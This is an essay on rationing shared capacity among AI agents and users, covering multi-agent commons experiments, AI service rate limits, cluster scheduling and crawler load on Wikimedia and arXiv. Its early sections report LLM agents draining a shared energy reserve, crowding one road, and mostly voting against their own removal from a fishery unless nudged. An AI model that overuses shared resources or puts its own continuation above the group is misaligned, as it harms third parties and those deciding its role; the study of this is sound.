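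After using their own power, the four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. When the reserve could replenish at least that much, it lasted. When it could replenish at most 9.17, the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have closed the gap by switching off some of their flexible demand, since it was less than half a kilowatt-hour per agent, compared with a nightly demand of 10. Instead, their requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 21 percent more than the reserve's maximum replenishment. The same agents faced the resulting shortages later. More than 90 percent of the power they had to take from the grid because the reserve had run short came in the second half of the game.

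Self-interest alone doesn't account for this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if each round counted 95 percent as much as the one before, so that service ten rounds ahead counted about 60 percent as much as service now. At 90 percent, which lowers that figure to about 35 percent, they would drain it much as the models did. The models may have given later rounds too little weight, or they may have failed to work out how the reserve recovered. Setting them to reason for longer greatly reduced the depletion with Gemini but made no clear difference with the other two.

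### Guidance and instructions

Read broadly, Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidance on third parties and side effects covers the delay that an agent causes on a shared server. But this harm is hard to weigh, because many strangers each lose only a few seconds and the request that causes the delay is ordinary. The agent would also need to know how busy the server is, because the same request delays others far less at a quiet hour.

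None of these experiments compares otherwise identical models with and without such guidance, so they don't show whether it changes how much an agent uses. The fishery results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are discouraging, but that model dates from October 2025, before Anthropic published its 2026 constitution.

There is better evidence that prompts can change resource use. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five agents that used the model Qwen3.5-35B and could not communicate. With a plain prompt, the resource lasted 26.5 percent of the 12 rounds on average. With a prompt designed to make agents divide up shared work, it lasted 85.2 percent, and the agents' total harvest rose from 155 units to 400. They ran 150 games with each prompt, 50 in each of three settings.

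The more successful prompt has each agent ask two questions. The first is whether anything one agent takes is lost to the others, in which case they should divide the resource. The second is whether someone has already divided it. If no one has, each agent works out a division and takes the part that matches its label, from A0 to A4. Without the first question, the resource lasted 67.9 percent of the game. Without the second, it lasted 58.1 percent, because agents divided the whole stock instead of the amount they could safely harvest.

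Asking agents to predict what the others would do helped much less. The resource lasted for 32 percent of the game with a standard prompt of this type and 16 percent with another. An agent that expects the others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest before they do. An instruction to think about other users may therefore backfire if the agent treats them only as competitors.

In a separate test of how much a short note can change an agent's willingness to make a sacrifice, Rehm had agents vote on a law that would permanently remove one of them from the fishery. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time. A note about duty to the community raised that to 91 percent, and a note telling agents to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5 percent. The test measured votes rather than catches. Still, a user who tells an agent to finish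 as fast as it can is in effect adding the second note, so ordinary instructions may override an agent's considerate disposition.

### What an agent can see

In most of these games, agents know the capacity or can see the state of the resource, but an agent that queries a website usually sees only how long its own request took. Yao and colleagues found that in groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they could see each other's actions but behaved erratically when they saw only the total, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their own gain.

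In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, fifty agents running on GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. If n of them took a road, the trip lasted 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. In one condition, which is closer to real infrastructure, each agent saw only the road it had taken and its travel time for the past five days.

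One run started with 21 agents on the first road and 29 on the second. In the next round, 29 were on the first and 21 on the second. Then all 29 left the first road, which was slower, while most of the others stayed put, leaving 2 agents on the first road and 48 on the second. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every round. Travel times in this condition were typically 96 minutes, compared with 60.8 minutes for agents that choose by coin toss. Each agent was reacting sensibly to a slow trip. Restraint wouldn't have helped, because the number of trips was fixed and the agents only had to spread out across the two roads.

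Reporting the previous day's travel times on both roads cut the average to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road cut it to 64. Adding a warning that many drivers might follow the tip raised the average to 95 minutes. The agents avoided a nearly empty road, although any one agent could have saved about 69 minutes by taking it. The warning added only three to five minutes for agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, at its default settings crowded onto one road with or without the warning. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning.

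When people and agents shared the roads, the people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. An agent that leaves capacity free on a real network could likewise make its own principal wait while less considerate users take that capacity. This supports Reid and colleagues' doubts about voluntary restraint.

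Small games probably overstate how much restraint to expect on real infrastructure. Each of five agents sharing a lake bears about a fifth of the damage it does, while an agent on a cluster with thousands of users bears almost none, and its task may be over before the queue builds up. But real agents run on a mixture of models and make requests at different times, which should break up some of the swings seen on the two roads.

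An operator could tell each agent how much delay its request would add for others, but none of these experiments tried that. The agents in the energy experiment emptied the reserve even though they knew that heavy use would hurt the whole group, themselves included. A message about other people's delay would therefore probably need to be combined with a price or a limit.

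## Rationing shared computing capacity

A company that sells access to an AI model can't serve every request at once when demand is high, so it limits how much each customer can use, charges more for faster service, or does both.

### Rate limits and usage windows

Developers who connect their software to Claude have separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. Anthropic's *Rate limits* puts the input limit for Claude Opus 5.5 at 2 million tokens a minute in the lowest standard tier and 10 million in the highest. The allowance refills continuously up to its maximum. A customer that stays off a busy service for an hour can use no more tokens afterwards than one that stayed off for a minute, so the limit doesn't reward restraint.

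It does reward steady use, because a burst of requests within a few seconds can exceed the limit even if the total for the minute doesn't. It also rewards reuse, because input that the service has already processed and stored doesn't count toward the limit. A customer that takes 80 percent of its input from this store can send 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. Reuse also reduces the servers' work, which helps other customers.

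OpenAI limits usage by organisation and project, and Anthropic by organisation. A company with a thousand agents therefore counts as one claimant and has to divide its allowance among them. Anthropic automatically moves organisations to higher tiers as they build up a usage history, much as airlines keep slots they have used. The limits are "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums", so a customer well below its limit may still find the service overloaded.

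Subscribers to Claude have usage windows instead. Anthropic starts a five-hour window when a subscriber sends a first message, and restores the full allowance when the window ends. Someone who plans to work hard from 9:00 to 14:00 could send a trivial message at 7:00. The allowance would then reset at noon, giving them two allowances for those five hours. A weekly limit restricts how often this helps. But any allowance left at a reset is lost, so subscribers have a reason to use it up first, however busy the service is.

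Unexpected resets also penalize saving. A user quoted in The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) complained of having "wasted" 80 percent of a remaining allowance that way. This is one person's complaint, but anyone saving an allowance would lose out in the same way. According to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*, the company also grants users of its coding agent Codex banked resets, which they can save and apply at any time before they expire. These resets don't penalize users for having held back.

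Anthropic used to lower the usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, at peak hours for some subscribers, which gave them a reason to move work to quieter times. Anthropic ended this practice in 2026 after a deal for more computing capacity, according to its announcement *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

### Priority, reservations and off-peak prices

Customers know which of their requests are urgent, and price tiers give them a reason to reveal it. OpenAI's *Flex processing* describes a cheaper, slower tier for work that can wait. When capacity is short, the service may refuse a request without charge, and the customer can try again later or resend it at the standard price. OpenAI's batch service charges the same rates as flex and promises completion within 24 hours, while flex promises no completion time, as Classmethod's *Try out OpenAI API Flex processing*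 points out. Customers save money by using flex for jobs that can wait, but risk a long delay if they use it for urgent ones.

OpenAI charges a premium for Fast mode. According to its *Fast mode FAQ*, if performance has already suffered and a customer's traffic is rising too fast, OpenAI may move some of that customer's requests to standard processing and charge the standard price for them. This rewards customers for increasing their use gradually.

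Some customers reserve capacity. Under Anthropic's Priority Tier, they committed to a number of tokens per minute for one to twelve months, and requests above that number got standard service. Anthropic still honours these commitments but no longer sells new ones, according to its *Service tiers*. A customer that has paid for a reservation has little reason to tell the provider when it won't need the capacity, unless the provider offers something in return.

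DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, varies its prices by time of day. Since August 16, 2026, a million output tokens from its V4 Pro model have cost $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. The previous price was $0.87, so even off-peak use now costs more than twice as much. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives the peak hours as 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. An agent can halve its cost by holding a job from 11:30 until noon.

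Doubling the price is probably too little at the busiest moments. In the textbook queue that handles ten requests a minute, an extra request delays the others 45 times as much when nine arrive each minute as when five do. The fixed hours could also create a new rush at noon, when all the waiting agents send their jobs.

### Fair shares based on past use

Many clusters belong to a university or company that doesn't want to charge its own staff. Such an owner can instead use a fair-share scheduler, which gives priority to the users who have had the least capacity so far. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) analyses one called Karma, in which users report how much they need in each round. If all jobs are equally valuable, users have no reason to request capacity they don't need.

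The incentives are worse when some jobs matter more than others. Suppose A and B share a cluster that runs two jobs an hour. A has two minor jobs now, worth 0.4 each, and B has none. In the next hour, A and B will each have two important jobs, worth 1 apiece. If A runs its minor jobs now, B gets priority in the next hour and runs both of its important jobs, so A ends up with 0.8. If A asks for nothing now, each runs one important job in the next hour, and A ends up with 1. A therefore leaves the cluster idle for the first hour, even though B has no jobs to run then.

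### Ration-by-schedule on a cluster

The air traffic rules can also work for a cluster where users book start times. Suppose three users, P, Q and R, have reserved starts for four jobs at 10:00, 10:15, 10:30 and 10:45. A fault then reduces capacity to one start every 30 minutes, and ration-by-schedule (RBS) assigns the remaining start times in the order of the original reservations.

| Job | Reserved start | Start under RBS | Start after P releases 10:00 |
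|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 10:00 | 10:00 | cancelled |
| Q1 | 10:15 | 10:30 | 10:00 |
| R1 | 10:30 | 11:00 | 10:30 |
| P2 | 10:45 | 11:30 | 11:00 |

P no longer needs P1, perhaps because an earlier run has already answered the question. P2 can't start before 10:45 because its data won't be ready. Unless P reports the cancellation, P1's 10:00 slot goes unused and P2 waits until 11:30. If P releases the slot, it can be filled through compression, the FAA's procedure for filling vacated slots. Q1 moves to 10:00, and P gets the 10:30 slot in exchange. P can't use that slot, so R1 takes it and P gets 11:00 for P2. Q1, R1 and P2 each start 30 minutes sooner.

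This schedule requires Q1 to be ready 15 minutes before its reserved start, while R1 starts at its reserved time. If neither Q1 nor R1 could start early, no job could use the 10:00 slot, so P's release would help nobody.

Moving every job up one place would have produced the same schedule here, so compression gives P no extra reward. If P2's data were ready by 10:30, P would get an extra reward, because compression would start P2 at that time, an hour sooner than without the release, and leave R1 at 11:00.

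Suppose P1 is still worth running, but P would give it up to get P2 done sooner. In the cluster's version of slot credit substitution (SCS), P would offer to give up the 10:00 slot if P2 can start between 10:45 and 11:00. The scheduler could move Q1 to 10:00 and R1 to 10:30, or move R1 to 10:00 and leave Q1 at 10:30. Both options free the 11:00 slot for P2. The first option requires Q1 to be ready early, and the second requires R1 to be. If neither job is ready early, the scheduler rejects the offer and P1 runs at 10:00 as planned.

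An airline dispatcher has to work out each conditional offer during a busy day. An AI agent could prepare one for every job its principal would be willing to drop, so these offers may suit agents better than they suited airlines.

### Job lengths and matching resources

The example assumes that the scheduler knows when the next job can start. A landing occupies the runway for a few minutes, but a computing job may last ten minutes or ten hours, and its user may not know which. If Q1 overruns by 20 minutes, R1 and P2 may start late too. If the scheduler stops jobs at the time limit their users requested, users have a reason to request more time than they expect to need, and the schedule fills up with time that nobody uses.

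Some rules do not rely on these estimates. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them and ignores the maximum length the customer set for the answer. A scheduler can pause some computing jobs and resume them later, which is impossible with a landing. Sivan and colleagues point out that training jobs tolerate interruptions much better than services that answer users directly.

One job may also need several resources at once, as some flights need both an airspace slot and a landing slot. If P1 had reserved 8 chips and Q1 needs 64, P's release of those 8 doesn't let Q1 start. The chips' arrangement matters too. At Google, a 64-chip job often needs its chips in a connected 4 × 4 × 4 cube. In about 1 percent of cases, Google's allocation system grants a team enough chips but can't find them in the right shape. In roughly 10 percent, the team has enough chips overall but too few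 at a particular location.

Google limits the complexity by rationing only the AI chips, which are usually the scarcest resource, and allocating processors, memory and network capacity in proportion. A version of compression for clusters could do the same, but it would still have to combine several released slots to make room for a large job.

### False reservations

A cluster user can invent a job with a single message, whereas an airline that publishes a flight weeks ahead needs an aircraft and a crew, and sells tickets for it. Suppose P does need P1 after all, but also books a fake job, P0, for 10:00, just behind P1. After the fault, RBS gives P1 the 10:00 slot and P0 the 10:30 slot, and pushes Q1, R1 and P2 back to 11:00, 11:30 and 12:00.

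P then cancels P0. P2 can't use the 10:30 slot, so compression gives it to Q1 and gives P the 11:00 slot in exchange. P2 takes that slot and R1 stays at 11:30. Without the fake job, R1 would have started at 11:00 and P2 at 11:30. The fake job therefore lets P2 start half an hour earlier and delays R1 by the same amount.

Requiring a deposit that users forfeit if the reserved job doesn't run could make fake jobs unprofitable. Suppose starting P2 half an hour sooner is worth 6 credits to P, and running a job costs 4 credits in usage charges. With a deposit of more than 6 credits, P would lose more than it gained by reserving a fake job.

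The deposit can't be too large, though, or an honest user might run a pointless job to get it back. If P really no longer needs P1, releasing the slot gains it 6 credits but forfeits the deposit, while running P1 anyway costs 4 credits. P therefore prefers to release the slot only if the deposit is less than 10 credits. Any deposit between 6 and 10 credits deters the fake job without encouraging pointless ones.

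If running a job is free, no deposit achieves both, because one below 6 credits leaves the fake job profitable and one above 6 makes it worthwhile to run a pointless job. Deposits therefore work best on clusters that also charge for use. The right amount is hard to set because the operator doesn't know what half an hour is worth to each user. The operator can at least refund deposits in full for cancellations made before a shortage. Honest users who cancel early then lose nothing, while P has to keep the fake reservation until the shortage to gain from it.

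Use-it-or-lose-it rules are a poorer fit. Airlines subject to such rules have flown extra flights just to keep their slots. Filling a reserved hour of computing with pointless work is much easier and costs nothing on a free cluster, but it would waste the capacity the rule was meant to release.

Audits of computing reservations can use better data than audits in air traffic. The operator can see which reservations led to jobs, how long the jobs ran, and when users cancelled the rest. If P cancels 5 percent of its reservations on ordinary days but 40 percent just after a shortage begins, it may be booking fake jobs. But honest users also drop unimportant jobs when capacity is scarce, just as airlines cancel more flights during a ground delay program. So an audit can justify a closer look or a temporary loss of priority, but it rarely proves that a particular reservation was false.

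### Compensating others without money

*Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, October 2026) presents a mechanism designed for settings such as university labs that share a cluster. It avoids the need to prove intent. It tracks how much each user's claims reduce the service others can expect, and makes users who have taken too much give way to others for a while.

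In their model, each of n users receives one new job per round, and a single server can run one job per round. Only the user knows how valuable its jobs are. A job that doesn't run stays in the user's queue but has a fixed chance of expiring after each round. The mechanism repeats four steps:

1. Each user in turn reports how many high-value jobs it has waiting. A job is high-value if it ranks in the top 1/n of what that user typically receives, so the top quarter if there are four users.
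2. The scheduler estimates how the report changes the number of high-value jobs that each other user can expect to run. It simulates the future twice, once with the actual report and once with a random report of the kind an honest user would make, and compares the results.
3. It records the difference in a separate account for each pair of users. If a user's accumulated harm to any other user exceeds a limit, the scheduler treats it as having no high-value jobs until the total falls back to the limit.
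4. It picks a user at random from those with at least one reported job, and that user runs its most valuable job.

Suppose two users, A and B, have jobs that expire immediately if they don't run. Each user has a high-value job half the time, and A reports first. If A claims to have one, B's chance of running a high-value job is 1/4, because B needs to have one and win the draw. If A reports none, B's chance is 1/2. If A is honest, B's chance averages 3/8. So each claim by A adds 1/8 of a job to its debt to B, and each report of none subtracts 1/8.

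If A is honest, it makes a claim half the time, so its debt averages around zero. If A makes a claim every round and the limit is ten jobs, its debt exceeds the limit after 81 rounds. From then on, A can make a claim only every other round, as often as an honest user would. B never receives a payment, but A compensates B by making no claim in the other rounds.

The guarantee compares each user's result with an ideal in which it runs the most valuable 1/n of its jobs without waiting. An honest user can expect at least a fixed fraction of that ideal, minus a loss that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round becomes small over many rounds. This holds whatever the other users do, even if they all conspire against that user.

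If jobs can't wait, the fraction is 75 percent with two users and at least 63 percent with any number. It is below 100 percent because several users sometimes have high-value jobs at once, while at other times nobody has one. The fraction approaches 100 percent as jobs become able to wait longer. Not even a planner who knew every job's value could guarantee everyone a higher fraction in all cases. A simple lottery among all users can do far worse, and may give a user no more than a tenth of the ideal when there are 100 users and a 10 percent chance of expiry.

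The scheduler can stop simulating once the two futures become identical, which soon happens as jobs run or expire. The average work per round grows with the square of the number of users, but not with the number of rounds.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: all jobs take one round and expire at the same known rate, the users stay the same and have equal shares, and the value of a user's next job doesn't depend on earlier ones. In practice, a lab's important jobs may arrive together before a conference deadline. If the lab has had a quiet spell first, its accounts will have built up some credit, but otherwise its honest reports could push it over the limit just when it needs the cluster most. On a public service, a user could also escape their debts by opening a new account.

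Lin and colleagues don't claim that everyone will be honest. A user with fewer valuable jobs than the definition allows may do better by reporting only the valuable ones, because other users' jobs then clear faster and leave less competition for the user's own later jobs. This dishonesty is welcome because the user is claiming less.

### Congestion prices inside Google

The Quota Marketplace, which Sivan and colleagues describe, charges teams internal credits for congestion. It allocates several hundred thousand AI chips to Google's teams for training models. Google sets each business unit's purchasing power, and the unit's managers give each team a regular income of credits. About once a minute, software bids on behalf of the jobs in each team's queue. The system then prices each type of chip so that demand matches supply.

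Each team gets the number of chips it needs or the number its bid can buy, whichever is smaller. Suppose there are 100 chips. Team A needs 80 and bids 300 credits, while team B needs 60 and bids 100. At a price of 4 credits per chip, A can buy 75 chips and B can buy 25, so all 100 are allocated.

If A needs only 50 chips and reports this, the price falls to 2 credits. A gets its 50 chips for 100 credits and keeps the other 200, and B also gets 50. A can spend those credits on any type of chip at any later time, whereas an airline that releases a slot gets only a better slot in the same program.

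The marketplace also makes false claims expensive by charging teams for the chips their jobs occupy. Teams can't book next week's chips for nothing and cancel later. But they have no guaranteed capacity, and the system interrupts jobs somewhat more often than fixed allocations do. To keep prices stable and prevent abuse, the marketplace lets a team bid only if the team could afford to keep spending at that rate for the next 120 minutes.

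Sivan and colleagues compare a marketplace for chips with a pool that has fixed allocations, each with hundreds of thousands of chips. Jobs occupied 93 percent of one popular type of chip in the marketplace and 75 percent in the other pool. Excluding jobs that ran without priority on otherwise idle chips, the figures are about 87 and 42 percent. Prices may not explain the whole gap, because the two pools may have had different kinds of jobs. The researchers also built the system themselves.

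Their evidence that prices changed behaviour is more convincing. When a new type of chip entered the marketplace at a very low price, teams adapted their software to use it, without orders from management. Demand soon pushed its price almost to that of a comparable older chip.

Credits cost teams no money, so a team that wants more chips can still lobby its managers for more income. If the managers give everyone more credits, each credit buys less and the business unit's total purchasing power stays the same. Agents might also learn to keep their bids low together, as two did in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. Google would lose no revenue, but the price would no longer reflect how scarce the chips were.

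The marketplace handles many chip types, jobs of different lengths and teams with different priorities, none of which fit Lin and colleagues' model. But the proof that it allocates chips efficiently assumes that no team is large enough to affect prices and that teams can predict future demand and prices. The mechanism without money protects each user against collusion and requires users only to count their most valuable jobs, which makes it more suitable for a few labs sharing one machine than for a company with thousands of teams.

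### When the provider sells the capacity

Google has no reason to make its own teams wait unnecessarily. A company that sells AI services has mixed motives, because it earns money from the customers who compete for its capacity. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Bergemann, 2026) studies this problem where customers adapt a model to their own tasks. A customer can put examples in each prompt, which takes relatively little computation, or fine-tune the model by training it further on the customer's data, which takes much more. Customers weigh accuracy against price and the congestion they face, but not against the delay they cause others.

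In the model, a higher price for computing always reduces congestion. Making fine-tuning more expensive, however, can increase congestion at first, before customers switch to putting examples in their prompts. This is probably because each fine-tuning job then uses more computing capacity. A provider that tried to relieve congestion by changing what each method costs could therefore make it worse. Harder tasks can reduce congestion if customers' data are so noisy that customers give up on adapting the AI model.

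Zhang and colleagues also prove that offering fine-tuning as well as prompt examples never lowers the provider's maximum profit, even though it may increase the load. Of the 21 AI platforms they reviewed, the share offering both rose from 9.5 percent in 2021 to 71.4 percent in 2025. This fits the theory, but customers' demand for fine-tuning could explain it just as well. The researchers used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to test how accurate the two methods are, but they did not test how customers respond to congestion.

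An efficient airport toll would charge each flight for the delay it causes others. A computing price set to maximize profit can reduce congestion without matching the delay that each request causes. It may be too high at quiet hours, when one more request delays hardly anyone. Customers also can't easily check whether a limit reflects a real shortage, because only the provider can see the total load.

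Providers also charge for usage beyond their limits. OpenAI lets some subscribers buy an instant reset, which starts their next weekly allowance early and cancels what remains of the current one, according to OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets*. Anthropic's subscribers can continue at pay-as-you-go prices after reaching a limit, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. Tighter limits would bring in more of these payments but could also drive customers to competitors. When Anthropic gained capacity in 2026, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for its paid plans, so at least some of the earlier restriction was probably due to a real shortage.

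## Open websites, public interfaces and paper archives

An open website serves anyone whose software can load a page, usually for free. Its operator often can't tell who is using it, whereas the operator of a computing cluster knows who its users are.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has measured what automated visitors cost it. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. They attributed most of the increase to programs that collect material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic.

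The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centers near its readers. People mostly read the same popular pages, so a copy is usually close by. Crawlers, programs that load pages in bulk, also visit pages that hardly anyone reads, and Wikimedia has to fetch those from its core data center. If the two percentages cover the same kinds of request, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be fetched from there. The external cost of a request therefore depends on the page as well as the hour.

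It also depends on how much spare capacity is left for surges in traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, Wikimedia could handle the 2.8 million views his English Wikipedia article received in one day. But many visitors also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, which doubled the network's normal traffic. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues write that the network should have coped, and they blame steady bot traffic for using up the capacity Wikimedia normally keeps free for such events.

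Bots made 35.49 percent of web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13 percent a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The newer figure is provisional and comes from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Both figures may be too low, because some bots pass for people. For example, Wikipedia's apparent surge of visitors from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

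### How senders slow down when data is lost

The internet's links have had this problem since the 1980s, and engineers solved it without prices or a central mediator. Computers send data in small packets. When more packets reach a link than it can carry, the router in front of it drops some. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, so the sender can tell when some are missing.

In classic congestion control, a sender transmits one more packet in each round trip than in the last as long as every packet arrives, and halves its rate when packets go missing. A round trip is the time a packet takes to arrive plus the time its acknowledgement takes to return. Newer versions use other formulas, and some also react to rising delay.

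Suppose A and B share a link that starts dropping packets when they send a total of 100 per round trip. A is sending 20 and B is sending 80. Both lose packets, so they halve their rates to 10 and 40. Each then adds one packet per round trip, and they reach the limit again after 25 round trips.

| Loss | A's rate before | B's rate before | A's rate after | B's rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 80 | 10 | 40 |
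| Second | 35 | 65 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Third | 42.5 | 57.5 | 21.25 | 28.75 |
| Fourth | 46.25 | 53.75 | 23.125 | 26.875 |

Each halving also halves the gap between A and B, and the equal increases leave it unchanged, so the two approach equal shares. Neither needs information about the link's capacity or the other's existence.

This works only if both run compliant software. If B ignored the losses and kept sending 80, A would climb to 20, drop to 10 and climb again, averaging 15. Most senders comply because congestion control comes with the operating system and few users think about it. This gives reason to hope that dispositions a developer trains into every copy of a model will also stay in place, since most customers may never try to change them.

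B can also get more capacity without breaking the rule, because congestion control shares a link roughly equally among connections, not among people. If B opens four connections and A opens one, B gets about 80 percent of the capacity.

Congestion control also doesn't protect the server at the other end. A request of a few hundred bytes fits easily through the network but can set off a long database search. Wikimedia therefore sends its own signal to programs that exceed their limit on its APIs, the interfaces through which software requests data. The signal is an error code, usually with a time to wait before trying again. If no time is given, MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* tells programs to wait at least five seconds or to back off exponentially, for example by waiting 5 seconds, then 10, then 20. For its bug tracker and code-review sites, the Wikimedia Foundation says a crawler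 should stop for at least 15 minutes after a server error.

### Crawling rules and names

Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. Petrillo and Müller write in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that some operators ignore the file and get around rate limits. Other operators are careless. New companies don't realise what their crawling costs, and several teams at one large company may each collect the same data. A clear message might change the careless operators' behaviour, but those who evade limits have presumably seen the rules already.

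Wikimedia also asks each program to send a user-agent, a line of text that names the program and gives a contact. About 33 percent of its API requests came without this identification, according to *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), an entry in Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker. In March 2026 Wikimedia began introducing limits that allow more requests from programs that identify themselves. The provisional figures MediaWiki published allowed 500 requests an hour from a program known only by its internet address and 10,000 from one that logged in. Bots approved by a wiki's community could make many more.

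Logging in raises the hourly limit twentyfold, which is a generous reward for a program with one address. But a scraper with more than 20 addresses can make more requests by staying anonymous. With 1,000 addresses, it can make 500,000 an hour, fifty times the limit for an honest program that logs in.

Scrapers do obtain that many addresses. In *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, Jonglez (2025) reported that the wiki of OpenWrt, an open-source project for internet routers, was receiving requests from a huge number of home connections in Brazil and elsewhere. Jonglez was "pretty certain" that AI companies were paying residents to relay the traffic, though he offered no proof of who was behind it. *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) describes a smaller version of the problem at Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, where a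 few users were making large volumes of complex requests through multiple addresses.

Counting claimants correctly is hard even when nobody is hiding their identity. OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data, sends its developers' contact details instead of the user's, so a limit per contact treats all its users as one claimant. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *rest gateway*, an engineer proposed in April 2026 to count by internet address instead. The engineer dropped the idea after a colleague objected that a bot from Oracle, a large software company, would then get "1000x the limits you grant to a researcher". Counting by address can also make the opposite error, treating many people as one claimant when they share an address at a university or internet provider. Another Wikimedia Phabricator entry describes a plan to set higher limits for them.

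### Signed identities

A website can't verify who sent a request from its user-agent string, because any program can send a well-known crawler's name. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. The agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website can then check that the request came from that operator, and can block a misbehaving agent without blocking a well-behaved one that has the same name.

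Signatures don't stop one principal from holding many keys. They could also let websites record everything a person's agent reads. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, proposes a system that separates wanted bots from unwanted ones, and keeps the wanted ones within limits, without tying a request to a specific sender.

Somebody must still decide how many credentials each principal gets. If new credentials are free, the scraper with 1,000 addresses can collect 1,000 of them. An AI developer could plausibly issue credentials to its own agents, because it already has billing details for many of its customers. But a scraper that runs a free model on its own machines has no developer to issue its credentials.

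### Users whose agents are shut out

Wikimedia has also decided to slow down and then block programs that don't follow its identification policy, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy* explains. Every such measure affects some people it wasn't meant for. In March 2026 Piotr Gackowski, a volunteer who had been making more than 100,000 edits a month, complained that two editing tools had stopped working for him. Kinzler (2026), a Wikimedia engineer, replied that the foundation couldn't distinguish such tools from commercial scrapers, but that the tools should work if their users logged in.

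Logging in takes a volunteer very little effort, but changing the tool to use the login is more work, and the person affected often can't do it. In *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, a discussion among OpenRefine users, one contributor had written a fix for the program's missing identification. Each organisation that runs the service would have to install the fix, and the contributor expected errors to continue even then.

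Other users had even less control over the cause. One Wikimedia contributor lost access to the task tracker because their work connection used a cloud company's address, as scrapers often do. The advice on Wikimedia Phabricator was to use a home connection or slow down. The Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Canada, uses software to collect its papers from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Montgomery (2026), of the institute, reported that arXiv's rate limits kept suspending this software.

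Cloudflare (2026) argues that whether a visitor is human is the wrong test, because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A blind person's screen reader or an assistant that summarises the news may look automated while serving one reader. The argument is persuasive, although Cloudflare sells traffic-sorting services and so benefits if sorting becomes more complicated. For a website short of capacity, it is more useful to know how much load a visitor adds and whether it will slow down when asked.

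### Charges per request

A price would let a website serve heavy users without judging their motives. Wikimedia sells high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise. Free accounts get 5,000 requests for individual items each month and a bulk copy twice a month, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Enhanced Free API Accounts*. Maltzan (2026) announced in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits* that heavy use was causing errors in arXiv's API. In response, a user suggested charging the AI companies that were presumably responsible. arXiv said it planned a new platform, probably with keys that identify each program.

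Charging for an API has a limited effect while the same content is free on the website. A company that wants to avoid the fee can scrape the site instead, which may burden the servers more. The charge therefore depends on identifying and blocking scrapers, which already fails against those that use many addresses.

A flat charge would also be inaccurate. Serving a popular Wikipedia article from a nearby copy takes almost no resources, while an obscure one has to come from the core data center. Crossref's new limits depend on the type of request, so they more closely reflect the resources each request uses.

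Even an exact charge for server load would not account for lost visitors. Wikipedia's human page views fell by 8 percent between March and August 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, Computing reports, and Wikipedia partly blames search engines' AI summaries. Petrillo and Müller point out that the projects need people to visit because some visitors become editors or donors. An agent that reads an article and passes on the answer may cause almost no delay but still deprive Wikipedia of a visitor. Clear credit and a link to the article would address that loss better than a congestion price.

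### arXiv's two papers a month

arXiv's scarcest resource is the time of the volunteers who check papers before they appear. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or one for every four or five papers.

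Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris, who announced the rule, called it a stopgap while the archive improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Previously, moderators restricted only people who submitted far more than one person could normally write.

arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September. Submissions had grown by an average of about 2.8 percent a month over the previous two years, which would have brought October to roughly 41,500. The author cap therefore had no visible effect on the total in its first month. But one month is weak evidence, because submissions vary with the season and might have risen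 even more without the cap.

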